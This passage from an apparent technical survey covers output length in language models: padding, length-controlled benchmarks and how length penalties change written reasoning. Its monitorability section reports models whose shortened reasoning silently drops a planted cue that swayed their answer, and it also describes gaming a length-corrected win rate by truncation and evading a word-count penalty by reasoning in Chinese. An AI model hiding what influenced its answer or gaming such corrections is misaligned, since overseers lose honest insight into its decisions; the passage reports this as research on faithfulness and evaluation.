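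Stronger models pad in less obvious ways. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared models' answers to legal questions with expert reference answers, which averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Most of the extra length consisted of headings, background and point-by-point treatment of undisputed legal requirements. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the models tested with only about 990 words. The models had no target length, but a model that pads without being asked will probably use the same material to reach a long target. Some readers may want this material, since a client needs more background than a lawyer does.

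Longer stories can contain more contradictions as well as more padding. *Lost in Stories* found that the number of consistency errors grew roughly linearly with length, so longer stories did not necessarily have more errors per page. In the biographies, however, the share of unsupported facts increased with length.

### The texts that reach the target are not a random sample

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 articles of 5,000 words each to train a model on, half on well-documented subjects and half on obscure ones. Suppose also that 40% of the articles on well-documented subjects reach the target length, but only 10% of those on obscure subjects do. If the developer keeps only the articles that are long enough, 200 are on well-documented subjects and 50 on obscure ones, so the well-documented share rises from 50% to 80%.

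Suppose that 30 of the 50 obscure articles reached 5,000 words through repetition. If the developer keeps them, the model learns to repeat itself in long articles on obscure subjects. If the developer removes them, the share of articles on well-documented subjects rises to 91%. Either way, the dataset no longer represents the subjects requested. Factual precision measured on the cleaned set will probably be too high, because most of the subjects on which the model ran out of facts are missing.

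Published studies make similar selections. Zhang and colleagues removed repetitive texts by hand before comparing the models' longest outputs with the limits their providers advertise. That is reasonable for measuring capacity, but the remaining texts can't show how often a very long request ends in a loop. He and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their comparison of quality because its texts were too short. Claude's creative writing scored 88.7%, the second-highest among the unmodified models, while LongWriter-8B had the lowest score, at 66.7%. Including Claude would have ranked it highly even though it wrote only 176 words, but excluding it hides its failure to write enough. Reporting the failure rate next to the quality score avoids both problems.

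This kind of selection is less of a problem for the factuality study. In *LIFEBench*, GPT-4o averaged within 10% of the target on English requests for 512 words, so few of the 500-word biographies it wrote for the factuality study are likely to have missed the target length.

### What to measure at long targets

Request several lengths for the same prompts, sample each one several times and keep everything, including the failures. At each requested length, record:

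- How each attempt ended: on target, too early, in a refusal or in a loop. An average length of 4,000 words could mean that every text had 4,000 words or that half had 8,000 and the rest were refusals.
- Precision, without adjusting for the actual length. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that concise answers were more faithful to their sources than verbose ones, and that the order reversed after a statistical adjustment for length. But the prompts differed precisely in the length they asked for, so the adjustment removes part of the effect a developer wants to measure.
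- The number of true claims and the number of false ones. Also check the answers against a list, drawn up in advance, of facts that a good answer should include.
- Repetition, as the share of sentences or lines that duplicate earlier ones. Exact matching misses restatements, so compare a sample by meaning too.
- New information per paragraph. List the claims in each paragraph and count those that no earlier paragraph has made. The scoring guide in *TVIR* (2026) asks whether each paragraph contributes something new, but gives only one score for the whole report. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) offers an automatic score that hardly moves when someone pads an answer with repeated or irrelevant text and rises much more when the added text is new and relevant. A false claim could presumably raise it too, so use it alongside precision.
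- Not keywords per word, if the software caps the number of keywords. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), nearly every answer reached the cap, and the resulting "information density" had a correlation of 0.98 with one divided by the word count.

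## What length pressure does to written reasoning

When training shortens a model's written reasoning from 5,000 tokens to 1,000, the model may be making the same argument in fewer words, or skipping steps and reaching its answer in a different way. Benchmark accuracy can't show which happened, since the final answer may be right in both cases.

### Which steps become rarer

Aggarwal and Welleck found that the mix of words in their L1 model's reasoning changed when they requested 4,096 tokens instead of 512. Relative to length, words for checking and self-correction were about twice as common in the long outputs, and words for drawing conclusions were two to ten times as common. Most words for exploring other approaches, though not "alternatively", were rarer in the long outputs.

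Some of the extra checking at long targets may be padding, which L1's exact-target reward encourages. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) found that the exact-target version of L1 used only 1.01 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, compared with 2.41 times for the original model.

*Just Enough Thinking* also counted phrases before and after training the same original model with a length penalty that adapts to each problem's difficulty. The trained model's solutions were on average 49% as long. These are the average counts per solution:

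| Kind of phrase | Before | After | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | 269.3 | 125.9 | 47% |
| Exploration ("what if") | 82.9 | 43.2 | 52% |
| Conclusion ("therefore") | 36.6 | 17.0 | 46% |
| Backtracking ("wait") | 34.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
| Planning ("first", "next") | 24.0 | 10.8 | 45% |
| Problem set-up ("given that") | 17.1 | 7.9 | 46% |
| Checking ("verify") | 7.1 | 2.4 | 34% |

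Uniform shortening would leave about 49% of each category, and most categories, including repetition and planning, are close to that. Only backtracking and checking fell clearly further. The paper instead describes the result as selective compression that cuts repetition and largely preserves planning.

A model can drop such steps without losing accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) reports a training method that removed 79% of words such as "but", "wait" and "hmm" while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to label the steps, which is more reliable than counting words. Backtracking fell from over 30% of the labelled steps to just above 10%, while the share of checking steps stayed about the same. The model's reasoning on AIME problems shrank from about 16,000 tokens to 5,300, and its accuracy rose slightly.

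### Predicting the model's next answer

These counts don't measure whether the remaining text still describes how the model decides. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model in three ways: with ThinkPrune's hard cut-off, L1's exact targets, and a group length penalty (GLP), which rewards correct answers for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same problem. They ran the L1 models with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings per model and 15 in all.

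Their first measure comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the tested model's answer, for example whether a certain patient has diabetes. It then guesses what the tested model will answer for a similar patient, once without the reasoning behind the first answer and once with it. If a₀ is the share of correct guesses without the reasoning and a₁ the share with it, then

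gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The gain is 1 if the reasoning makes every guess correct, 0 if it doesn't change accuracy and negative if it lowers accuracy. For Olmo3-7B before length training, 64.2% of guesses were correct without the reasoning and 77.9% with it, so the gain was 13.7 / 35.8, or 0.38. The questions came from seven datasets. Six involve predictions about a person, such as whether an employee will leave, and one is about whom a self-driving car should spare.

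After length training, the gain was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, L1 training roughly halved it, to between 20% and 22%.

A lower gain can mean that the reasoning leaves out what matters. It can also mean that the model's answers have become less regular. If a model answers yes to the same question in six samples out of ten, nobody can guess its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good the reasoning is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question and measured consistency, the share that matched the most common answer:

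| Model | Before | ThinkPrune | GLP | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 | L1, 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% | 88.0% | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Olmo3-7B | 91.9% | 91.5% | 88.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 83.2% |

They also calculated the maximum possible gain, which a perfect guesser would get by always knowing the model's most common answer. For Olmo3-7B, this ceiling fell from 73% to as low as 47%. The lower ceiling explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. In two others, both L1 settings of Qwen3-4B, it explains only about a quarter, so the reasoning itself probably became less informative there.

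Across the 15 settings, the change in gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. The 0.87 is less informative than it looks, because inconsistent answers lower the gain whatever the reasoning contains. The settings also aren't independent. On mathematics problems, the L1 version of Olmo3-7B wrote 1,231 tokens when asked for 512 and 1,422 when asked for 3,000, so its three settings are almost repeats of one another.

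Still, the table contains good evidence that shortness alone isn't the cause. All three L1 models were slightly less consistent when asked for 3,000 tokens of reasoning than when asked for 512. If shortness alone were the cause, they should have been more consistent at the longer length.

The reasoning did get worse in one kind of case, where the second question differs from the first in a way that changes the model's answer. Even before length training, showing predictors the reasoning made them 2 to 3 points less accurate on these questions. For one patient, Olmo3-7B considered her low genetic risk but answered no because of her glucose level. A second patient differed only in having medium genetic risk. All three predictors who read the reasoning expected another no, but the model answered yes, as all three had predicted without the reasoning. Length training lowered accuracy on such questions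 by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### The diabetes questions

Olmo3-7B lost the most on the diabetes questions. Before length training, it answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. Its consistency was 99.4%. A reader could learn this rule from the reasoning about one patient and apply it to the next, and the gain was 76.7%.

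After L1 training, when asked for 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose, and about a quarter for those with normal glucose. Consistency fell to 83.5% and the gain fell to 11.8%. In its reasoning, the model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three groups are equally large and someone predicts the model's answers from glucose alone, guessing yes for the diabetic range and no for everyone else. These predictions are right more than 99% of the time before training, but only 72% of the time afterwards (91%, 50% and 75% in the three groups). The trained model still answers yes more often at higher glucose levels, so the reasoning isn't exactly false. But the model no longer follows the rule reliably, and nobody can tell that from a single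 answer.

### When inconsistency is a bias

Random variation can bias a model's answers if the model used to give nearly everyone in a group the same answer, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out as they normally would. For patients with normal glucose, the share of yes answers started at about 1%, so added randomness could hardly do anything but raise it. The rise to 25% is a systematic shift toward wrongly diagnosing diabetes in this group, even if each individual answer is a matter of chance.

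After training, the model broke its old rule in 9% of samples for diabetic glucose, about 25% for normal glucose and about 50% for prediabetic glucose. These rates would have been about equal if training had only replaced a fixed share of answers with coin tosses. So the model had also become more inclined to answer yes, especially in borderline cases.

The training rewarded correct mathematics of a requested length, but it also changed which patients the model called diabetic and how the model explained those decisions.

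An average over tasks can hide such a change. In the same setting, average consistency over all seven datasets fell by 7.5 points, less than half the drop on diabetes. On some tasks, consistency rose. For predicting whether a bank's customer will respond to a marketing campaign, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and the gain rose by about 20 points. Higher consistency isn't always better, though, because a model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly consistent.

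### Shorter and more informative

The gain did not shrink in four settings, including when ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and that of Olmo3-7B by 29%, and when L1 was used on Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens.

The most striking exception is GLP on Qwen3-8B. The reasoning became 65% shorter, at around 350 tokens, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Consistency stayed at 90.9%, so steadier answers can't explain the improvement. The improvement is small, since predictors who saw the reasoning guessed correctly 78.9% of the time instead of 77.8%, but it shows that they didn't need about two thirds of the original text.

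The same method shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and lowered its gain from 32.7% to 23.0%, mostly because its answers became less consistent. A length reward that was harmless on one model may therefore harm a smaller model in the same family.

### Does the reasoning still mention an influence?

For the second measure, which covers a narrower use of written reasoning, Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted a cue that pushed a model toward a particular answer. Another model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the first model. One set of cues revealed the user's own views, to test whether the model would adapt its advice to please the user. The other added a sentence to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour option A when option A was wrong.

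Scoring the monitor takes some care, because the model would sometimes have given the suggested answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20% of the time without the cue and 50% with it. Then at least 30 of every 50 such answers, or 60%, are due to the cue, and a monitor that flags 60% of them gets full marks for detection. With f for the share it flags and e for the share due to the cue, the score is

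min(1, f/e) · √(t₀ · t₁)

t₀ is the share of answers it correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and t₁ is the same share when there is a cue but the model gives another answer. If f is 30% and t₀ and t₁ are both 90%, the score is 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45. The score is 0 if it flags everything or nothing.

For the users' views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning texts still opened by summarizing the user's profile and related the answer to it. Mentioning the user's politics takes one sentence, far fewer than explaining how to weigh eight facts about a patient.

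The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy shortening. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with L1 at 512 tokens they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Scores fell more when the reasoning was shortened more relative to the original model's. The number of tokens left was a poor predictor of the score. Olmo3-7B with L1 at 512 tokens wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

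In one question, a 15-year-old develops a high fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The right answer is dantrolene, but the cue claims that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Qwen3-8B followed the cue both before and after L1 training. It gave the cue as its reason before training, but afterward, at 512 tokens, it argued for cyproheptadine on clinical grounds without mentioning the cue. The share of cue-matching answers in which the monitor found no mention of the cue rose from 6% to 40%.

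Qwen3-4B kept the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion reached on medical grounds in 37% of cases, up from 11%. For example, it wrote "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The scoring counts these cases as undetected influence, although a human reader would at least see the cue.

Training also changed how far the models followed the medical cues. The claim about what doctors most often choose raised Olmo3-7B's rate of giving the suggested answer by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 after GLP. The models did not become more inclined to please users.

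### The kind of pressure matters

The effect of shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning depended on more than how much it was shortened. On general-knowledge questions, the GLP version wrote an average of 382 tokens of reasoning, compared with 1,438 for the L1 version at 3,000 tokens. The gain rose by 3.3 points with GLP and fell by 4.6 with L1.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found a similar pattern in how Qwen3-8B handles harmful requests. They counted safe responses to 400 such requests, with an AI judge that agreed with human annotators in 90% of a sample:

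| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.8% | 682 |
| L1, exact target | 58.8% | 553 |
| TokenSkip (drops tokens from the reasoning) | 65.3% | 500 |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 880 |
| DPO on short, good answers | 65.0% | 648 |

Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for L1's ten-point drop. Further training may overwrite the effects of safety training, or the lost text may have included reasoning about the harm. The lost text can't fully explain the drop, because TokenSkip produced less text than L1 and lost only 3.5 points. The instruction to be concise also made these responses less safe, even though it made them longer.

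L1 made Qwen3-8B slightly better at recognising questions that the supplied text can't answer, from 75.8% to 79.0%, but made a 1.5-billion-parameter model much worse, from 51.0% to 34.6%. It cut the smaller model's output on these questions by 65% and the larger one's by 29%, which may explain part of the difference.

A single token budget constrains some questions more than others. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), training with a budget of 2,048 tokens raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.5 points on examples where its reasoning had been under 512 tokens. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on examples where the reasoning had been between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens.

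How length is measured can also affect the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, but models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would find very few words.

### Length pressure or further training?

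Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their trained models with the originals, but not with models that had the same mathematics training and no length pressure. Some of the lost consistency may therefore come from the mathematics training rather than the length pressure. L1 training in particular seems to have done general damage. Olmo3-7B solved 92% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark before L1 training and between 67% and 71% after it, while the ThinkPrune and GLP versions of all three models stayed at 90% or above.

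That may not reflect L1 at its best. The study used 2,223 training problems, compared with 40,000 for the original L1, and trained adapters, small sets of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. All three models were small, and all the training was on mathematics while the tests were on other subjects. Training on a mixture that included medical or business decisions might preserve consistency better. The study also doesn't cover agents that carry out long tasks, because even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the available tests reliably.

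Experiments that change only the prompt avoid the problem of further training, but their results disagree. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, told open models to keep to a token budget or to skip their reasoning. Both instructions made the models more inconsistent. They more often gave different answers to the same question in different settings, changed their answers to follow a misleading hint, and gave explanations that didn't match their reasoning.

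*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that allowing models between 0 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning did not reliably strengthen or weaken six classic decision biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. However, actual reasoning lengths varied much less than the limits. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose only from 437 to 620. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of its answers. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the experiment is a fair test of some reasoning against none, but it provides little evidence about cutting long reasoning short.

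## Using length control to compare models fairly

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 everyday requests. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) also compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. The model won 64.3% of the time when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. This difference of 41 percentage points is as large as the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo under ordinary prompts.

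Judges are sometimes right to prefer the longer answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), medical answers that were twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one set of questions, but they may also have contained more of what a patient needs to know. Pairs that humans rated as equal give clearer evidence of bias. Mikhailov and colleagues report that when human annotators rated two answers as equal and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

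Evaluators can keep length from determining the ranking by adjusting the scores afterwards, giving every model the same length limit, or comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's decisions. It predicts the probability that model m beats the baseline b on a prompt x:

σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

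Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the DPO formula. The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. The variable d is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. Because tanh levels off, each extra word matters less as the difference in length grows.

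The length-controlled win rate is what the regression predicts when d is zero. In an invented example, suppose that θₘ − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 1, the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the last term is zero. The predicted win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Setting d to zero removes the length term, so the length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

This table gives the win rates of four models, in percent, before and after the adjustment:

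| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: adjusted | Detailed: raw | Detailed: adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

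The adjustment removes nearly all the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1's score still varies by 12 points. The prompt can also change the ranking. Mixtral is slightly ahead of the older GPT-4 when both are prompted to be concise, but 6.5 points behind it under ordinary prompts. The remaining differences may be justified, since a concise answer may have left out something important.

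The adjustment also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Voters may also favour long answers, so a closer match with their votes doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

A regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content that makes an answer longer. If a model's answers are longer because they include the exceptions to a rule, and the judge scores them higher for including those exceptions, the adjustment may remove that increase too.

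Length control is also unreliable when a model's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's, because there are few comparisons at equal length on which to base the adjustment. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval prompts in five length ranges. The model's ordinary answers average 364 words.

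| Range requested | Average words | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Between the last two ranges, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the adjusted win rate by 18. Quality may have dropped that much, but the larger fall is more likely due to the lack of comparisons at equal length.

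A developer who knows the formula can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In the resulting data, the model loses only when its answers are short, so the regression predicts that it would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

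A simpler correction averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. This correction was much easier to exploit. The same trick raised the score by 41 points because one of the two groups contained only a handful of answers, all intact.

### The same limit for every model

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that even the adjusted win rate of one trained model varied between 23% and 29% depending on the limit in the prompt. The paper argues that many requests don't specify how long the answer should be. For example, "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper's solution is to put a limit in the prompt and require every model to stay within it.

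Three strong models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, each answered 802 AlpacaEval prompts without any length request. For each prompt, the shortest of the three answers sets the word limit and serves as the baseline. The tested model then gets the prompt with an instruction to stay within that limit. An answer over the limit loses automatically. If the answer fits, an AI judge compares it with the baseline, but is given the original prompt without the limit.

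These rules do not remove the judge's length bias. The baseline answer is exactly as long as the limit, so an answer that fits the limit can't be longer than the baseline. A judge that favours length will therefore tend to favour the baseline, especially when the tested answer is far below the limit. If the limit is 150 words, a complete answer of 70 words may lose to a wordier one of 150, so the safest length is just under the limit.

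A model whose natural length is near the limit therefore has an advantage, even if it is bad at following length requests. Mistral Large's ordinary answers were within the limit for 50% of the prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo's for only 9%. An ordinary answer from one of the three models can fit only if it was the shortest, so Mistral Large's answers set about half of the limits. If both models ignored the limit and won half of the comparisons in which their answers fit, Mistral Large would score 25% and GPT-4 Turbo about 4%.

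The next table shows the results when the prompt did include the limit. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the win rate among answers that fit the limit.

| Model | Over the limit, no request | Over the limit, with request | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.1% | 46.1% | 29.9% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
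| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large have almost the same overall win rate. But counting only each model's answers that fit the length limit, GPT-4 Turbo wins 55% of the time and Mistral Large wins 35%. Their overall rates are close because Mistral Large exceeds the limit much less often, probably partly because of the length it writes by default.

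Natural length matters less for a model that follows instructions well. Llama 3 70B's ordinary answers exceeded the limit for 84% of the prompts, but when the prompt stated the limit, only 10% of its answers were too long, and it had the highest win rate of the four models. The last column isn't a perfect measure of quality either, since staying within the limit may be easier on easy prompts.

An automatic loss for overlong answers is reasonable when the product has a real limit, such as a text message, because an answer that exceeds it is useless. In a general ranking of answer quality, the rule gives a lot of weight to how well models count words. Evaluators can reduce the advantage of models whose usual length already fits the limit by testing several limits, including some well below the usual length of any of the models.

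### Matching each answer with a reference

Hu and colleagues used the answers in the five length ranges as references in a benchmark called AdapAlpaca. They had told GPT-4 Turbo that each reply "must only be within" the given range of words. The software compares each answer from a tested model with a reference from the same range, so a 250-word answer is compared with a reference of 200 to 400 words and a 650-word answer with one of 600 to 800. The tested model can therefore answer at its natural length. The matching is loose, because a 210-word answer is compared with references that average 355 words.

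To check the method, 25 people from the tech industry, all with expertise in language models, compared answers by GPT-4 Turbo with the original baseline and with the matched references. The answers came from three prompts. One asked for a concise answer, one for a detailed answer, and the "quality enhancement" prompt for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical. These are the win rates in percent:

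| Prompt | Original baseline: people | Original baseline: AI judge | Original baseline: AI judge, adjusted | Matched reference: people | Matched reference: AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The judge's win rates were within about a point of the human ones with matched references, but 3 to 5 points too high with the original baseline.

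The length-controlled win rate for concise answers is 24 points above the human one, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that adjusting for length afterwards doesn't work. But the people compared answers of different lengths, while the adjusted rate estimates the result at equal length. Human votes on matched references are a fairer comparison, and there the gap is under 6 points. The adjusted rate was still nearly 10 points too low for the quality-enhanced answers. For concise answers by Llama 3 70B, it was 25.7%, although people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% of the time.

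In this test at least, people shared the AI judge's preference for longer answers, and disliked the concise ones even more than the judge did. Whether an evaluator should correct for a preference that readers share depends on why they have it. Wanting more detail is a good reason to prefer a longer answer, but taking length as a sign of effort is not.

The references also differ in quality. The judge preferred the shortest references to GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers only 21% of the time, compared with 71% for those of 600 to 800 words, as the table of length ranges shows. Two models that both score 50% on AdapAlpaca may therefore have been compared with references of very different quality. Each reference also has the flaws of GPT-4 Turbo's answers at that length, such as missing caveats in the short ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a length can change its meaning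 or quality.

Matching can still help show whether an improvement comes from length. The average answer of TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, grew from 184 to 267 words after DPO. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the original baseline and by 7.0 points against matched references, so most of the improvement remained. However, many of its answers fell into a longer length range after DPO and were therefore compared with different references.

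An evaluator can avoid generated references by using only pairs of answers that happen to be about the same length. *reWordBench* (2025) compared answers chosen with two reward models and kept the pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. This left 100 to 250 pairs per test, and the answers chosen with the improved reward model won 52% to 58% of them. Even with 250 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so 52% can't be distinguished from a tie.

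### Reversing which answer is longer

In some evaluations, the better answer is almost always the longer one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers took part in the study, and in pairwise comparisons they preferred the draft written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But the draft written to the higher standard was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the excellent drafts were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones.

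Adjusting these results for length afterwards could have been misleading. The lawyers preferred the higher-level draft 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest (up to 337 words) and 66% of the time when it was largest (over 960 words). From a regression on the difference, one could easily conclude that length hardly mattered. But the data contained almost no cases in which the better draft was shorter, so Yang and colleagues created some.

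They kept each excellent draft and had Claude write a new good or intermediate one. The new draft was to be longer than the excellent one by as much as the old draft had been shorter. If the excellent draft has w_E words and the old lower-level draft has w_B, the target is

T = 2w_E − w_B

For example, with 1,500 and 800 words, the target is 2,200. The prompt asked for that number of words, give or take 2%. The software accepted the first complete draft that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent draft. After a failed attempt, it multiplied the requested length by the target and divided by the actual length to get the next request. If the first attempt came to 1,900 words, the next request would be for 2,200 × 2,200 / 1,900, or about 2,547 words. Each adjustment was limited to a factor between 0.8 and 1.25.

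Twelve of the lawyers then judged new versions of pairs they had seen before. This is how often they preferred the excellent draft:

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent draft longer | Excellent draft shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Suppose that being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437. This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the excellent drafts' original advantage. The estimate is imprecise because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 94%.

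Yang and colleagues warn that this share doesn't necessarily reflect bias. Longer drafts may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating drafts until they reach a word count may alter their quality in other ways. The 66% overstates the lawyers' preference for length itself if the new drafts gained useful analysis, and understates it if they gained padding. Regenerating the lower-level drafts at their old length would be a useful control, because it would show how much regeneration alone changes the lawyers' choices. Another control would be to put both drafts through the same rewriting steps.

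### Length-balanced training data

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the judge. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* does this without retraining, by estimating the average reward for answers of similar length and subtracting it from each score. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard test by 3.1 points on average. Like the regression in AlpacaEval, it may remove credit for useful content that makes an answer longer.

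Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. They started with 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer, A, was longer than the other, B. GPT-4o mini then made two kinds of variants:

- A version of an answer with the same meaning but a different length, for example with filler removed. One such version, A′, has the content of A at about the length of B.
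- A version with about the same length but different content. One such version, A″, is as long as A but worse, for example because it lacks details.

If a reward model prefers answer A to answer B, but prefers B to A′, a version of A with the same meaning but a different length, the preference for A may have come from its length. Kim and colleagues counted a pair as length-biased when more than half of such variants reversed the reward model's choice, which happened for 47% of the pairs. For these pairs, they trained the model to prefer B to A′ and A to A″. The two answers in each comparison are about equally long, so the model can't use length to tell which is better.

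The labels are uncertain because they depend on a small reward model. If that model is inaccurate even when the lengths are equal, the reversal doesn't show that B is better. Shortening A may also have removed something useful, although Kim and colleagues used a separate classifier to filter out variants whose meaning had changed.

Retraining raised one reward model's accuracy from 25% to 49% on pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 49% to 51%. Random guessing would get 50% on either test. Retraining had therefore removed the model's preference for longer answers without demonstrably improving its ability to judge quality.

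The results were more encouraging when Kim and colleagues used the reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. Its answers were 45% shorter than those of a model trained with the original reward model, but its raw win rate was higher (32.6% versus 28.5%). Since AI judges usually favour longer answers, the shorter ones were probably better.

### Reward models that prefer short wrong answers

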